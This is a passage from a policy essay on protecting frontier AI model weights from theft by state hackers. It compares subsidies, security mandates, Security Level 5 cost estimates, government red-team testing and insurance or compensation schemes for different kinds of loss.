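Compensation leaves the thief with the model, so only spending on prevention reduces the loss to national security. Developers are unlikely to spend enough on it themselves. Nevo gives two reasons in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*: a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and one that spends heavily on security falls behind if its rivals don't. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, also writes in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that private firms will probably underinvest. Companies have a further reason to underinvest in research, since competitors share the benefit without paying for it. LawAI makes this point about safety research,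 and it applies equally to research on tamper-resistant chips.

Governments can also provide help that developers can't buy. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command stage a mock attack on important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, break-ins and state hacking techniques that commercial testers cannot replicate. Some tests would use an insider's credentials to see whether the defences would stop a rogue employee. Intelligence agencies may learn that a foreign service is targeting a company, and could warn the company if its staff had security clearances. The agencies could also help vet employees.

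Weights are easier to guard than most secrets. IAPS notes that the files run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation. A data centre can also physically limit how fast information leaves the machines that hold them. A one-terabyte file would take about 93 days to copy over a link limited to one megabit a second, which would give defenders time to notice even if every other protection had failed. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, accepts that stopping state hackers is extremely hard but thinks that weights are a good focus for defensive effort.

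A government can decide to compensate victims after a theft, but prevention has to start well before one. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on measures that take years, such as constructing buildings and getting chip makers to add security features.

### What would the highest security level cost?

Security Level 5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels. Thiergart and colleagues say it should stop attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their draft standard requires a network with no outside connections, separate enclosures for the weights and close vetting of staff. They aim to make this possible by 2028 or 2029. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives a less optimistic timeline, suggesting that the research could take five years.

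Nevo gives the main public cost estimate, saying that full-scale facilities at this level would need "tens of billions in funding". That covers whole data centres, including the computers. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts an ordinary one-gigawatt AI data centre at $35 billion to $60 billion. Much of Nevo's figure could therefore be the cost of capacity that companies would build anyway. There appears to be no public estimate of the cost of the security alone. If it added 10 percent to the cost of a $40 billion facility, it would cost $4 billion, but the 10 percent is only a guess.

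A smaller facility could run finished models without training new ones. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that such centres are possible now with proven technology. They would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be better suited to a government that wants to protect a few dangerous models than to a company that serves millions of customers and updates its software constantly. The weights would still be exposed during training unless the developer trained the model somewhere equally secure.

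Delay could cost as much as construction. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt US data centre a year late costs more than $500 million over its life. If that cost scales with capacity, a year's delay to a one-gigawatt centre would cost more than $5 billion. These rules would also slow research. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limits on moving data could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

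### Why should taxpayers protect rich companies?

Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in one quarter of 2026 and could pay $3.1 billion for security without help. A 91 percent subsidy would give a company like that $2.8 billion, including about $0.6 billion for security it would have bought anyway. The state could avoid paying that $0.6 billion by subsidising only spending above $0.7 billion.

The government could also require the developer to spend the $3.1 billion itself. In the model, this rule produces the same security as a subsidy. If it covered every American developer, none would fall behind a domestic rival by complying, which answers Nevo's point about competition, at least within the United States. Foreign rivals would still gain some advantage, and the expense might put a small developer out of business.

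The objection is strong against paying for ordinary locks, software updates and staff training. It is much weaker against spending on intelligence, mock attacks and shared research, which a company could not buy at any price or would have little reason to fund for its rivals.

Public money could also go to waste. A developer with a security grant has an incentive to describe normal building costs as security costs. The chips in a government-owned data centre could be out of date within a few years, or the centre could stand half empty because researchers dislike working there. Nevo would start with a feasibility study and small pilot sites, which would limit how much the government could lose on a bad design.

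The most serious objection is that the defences might fail. IAPS notes that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. *Implications of the AI security gap* quotes RAND's finding that some experts thought Level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the best state attackers. If the second group is right, the model's best level of spending against those attackers falls to zero. A rival might also get much of the same ability through distillation.

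But security can be worth buying even if it doesn't stop every attacker. The same measures would keep out criminals and weaker states, and delaying a theft by a year or two would greatly reduce the stolen model's commercial value. The case for very expensive Level 5 facilities is weaker than for the cheaper measures, and depends on how dangerous the models become.

### Which combination suits which loss?

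**Grants tied to a standard** suit the loss to national security and misuse that nobody could trace back to the theft. Only developers that met the standard would get public money, which would fund security measures they would not buy themselves. A suitable standard is hard to find. The US standards agency NIST has drafted a security guideline for AI data centres, but it emphasises building operators more than model owners, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards do too little to protect checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. The standard from Thiergart and colleagues is much stricter but still a first draft.

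The government could hold back part of each grant until its own hackers had tried and failed to steal the weights. Passing this test wouldn't prove the system secure, but it would be harder than passing a checklist review.

**Cover only for certified developers** suits legal liability to identifiable victims, such as a cloud customer whose own model is stolen from the same data centre. It works best if the law first makes developers liable, because the spending model suggests that cover for their own losses is too small a reward to persuade them to invest in top-level security. Certification would also need the government's help. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that governments give insurers summary scores from classified tests of models. Governments could also share the results of mock attacks in this way, without revealing how the attackers got in.

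**Compensating third parties but not the developer** suits harm from misuse. In the model, this leaves security spending at $0.7 billion because the developer never had to pay for that harm. Trout warns that national compensation funds with flat charges create the worst moral hazard of any insurance, but this risk arises mainly when a fund replaces liability. The government could reduce the risk by keeping the right to recover its payments from a careless developer.

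Victims should not have to prove that a stolen model was involved, since many never could. A general cyber backstop would avoid this problem by covering losses from a catastrophic attack regardless of the tools used. It would have to include losses that insurers' war exclusions leave uncovered, or it could leave out victims of attacks by the states most likely to steal weights.

None of these arrangements would compensate the developer for its lost competitive value, and governments probably shouldn't do so. The owners earn the profits from the model, and the fear of losing those profits is the developer's main reason to spend anything on security. Ordinary cyber insurance can continue to cover most of the cost of the investigation.
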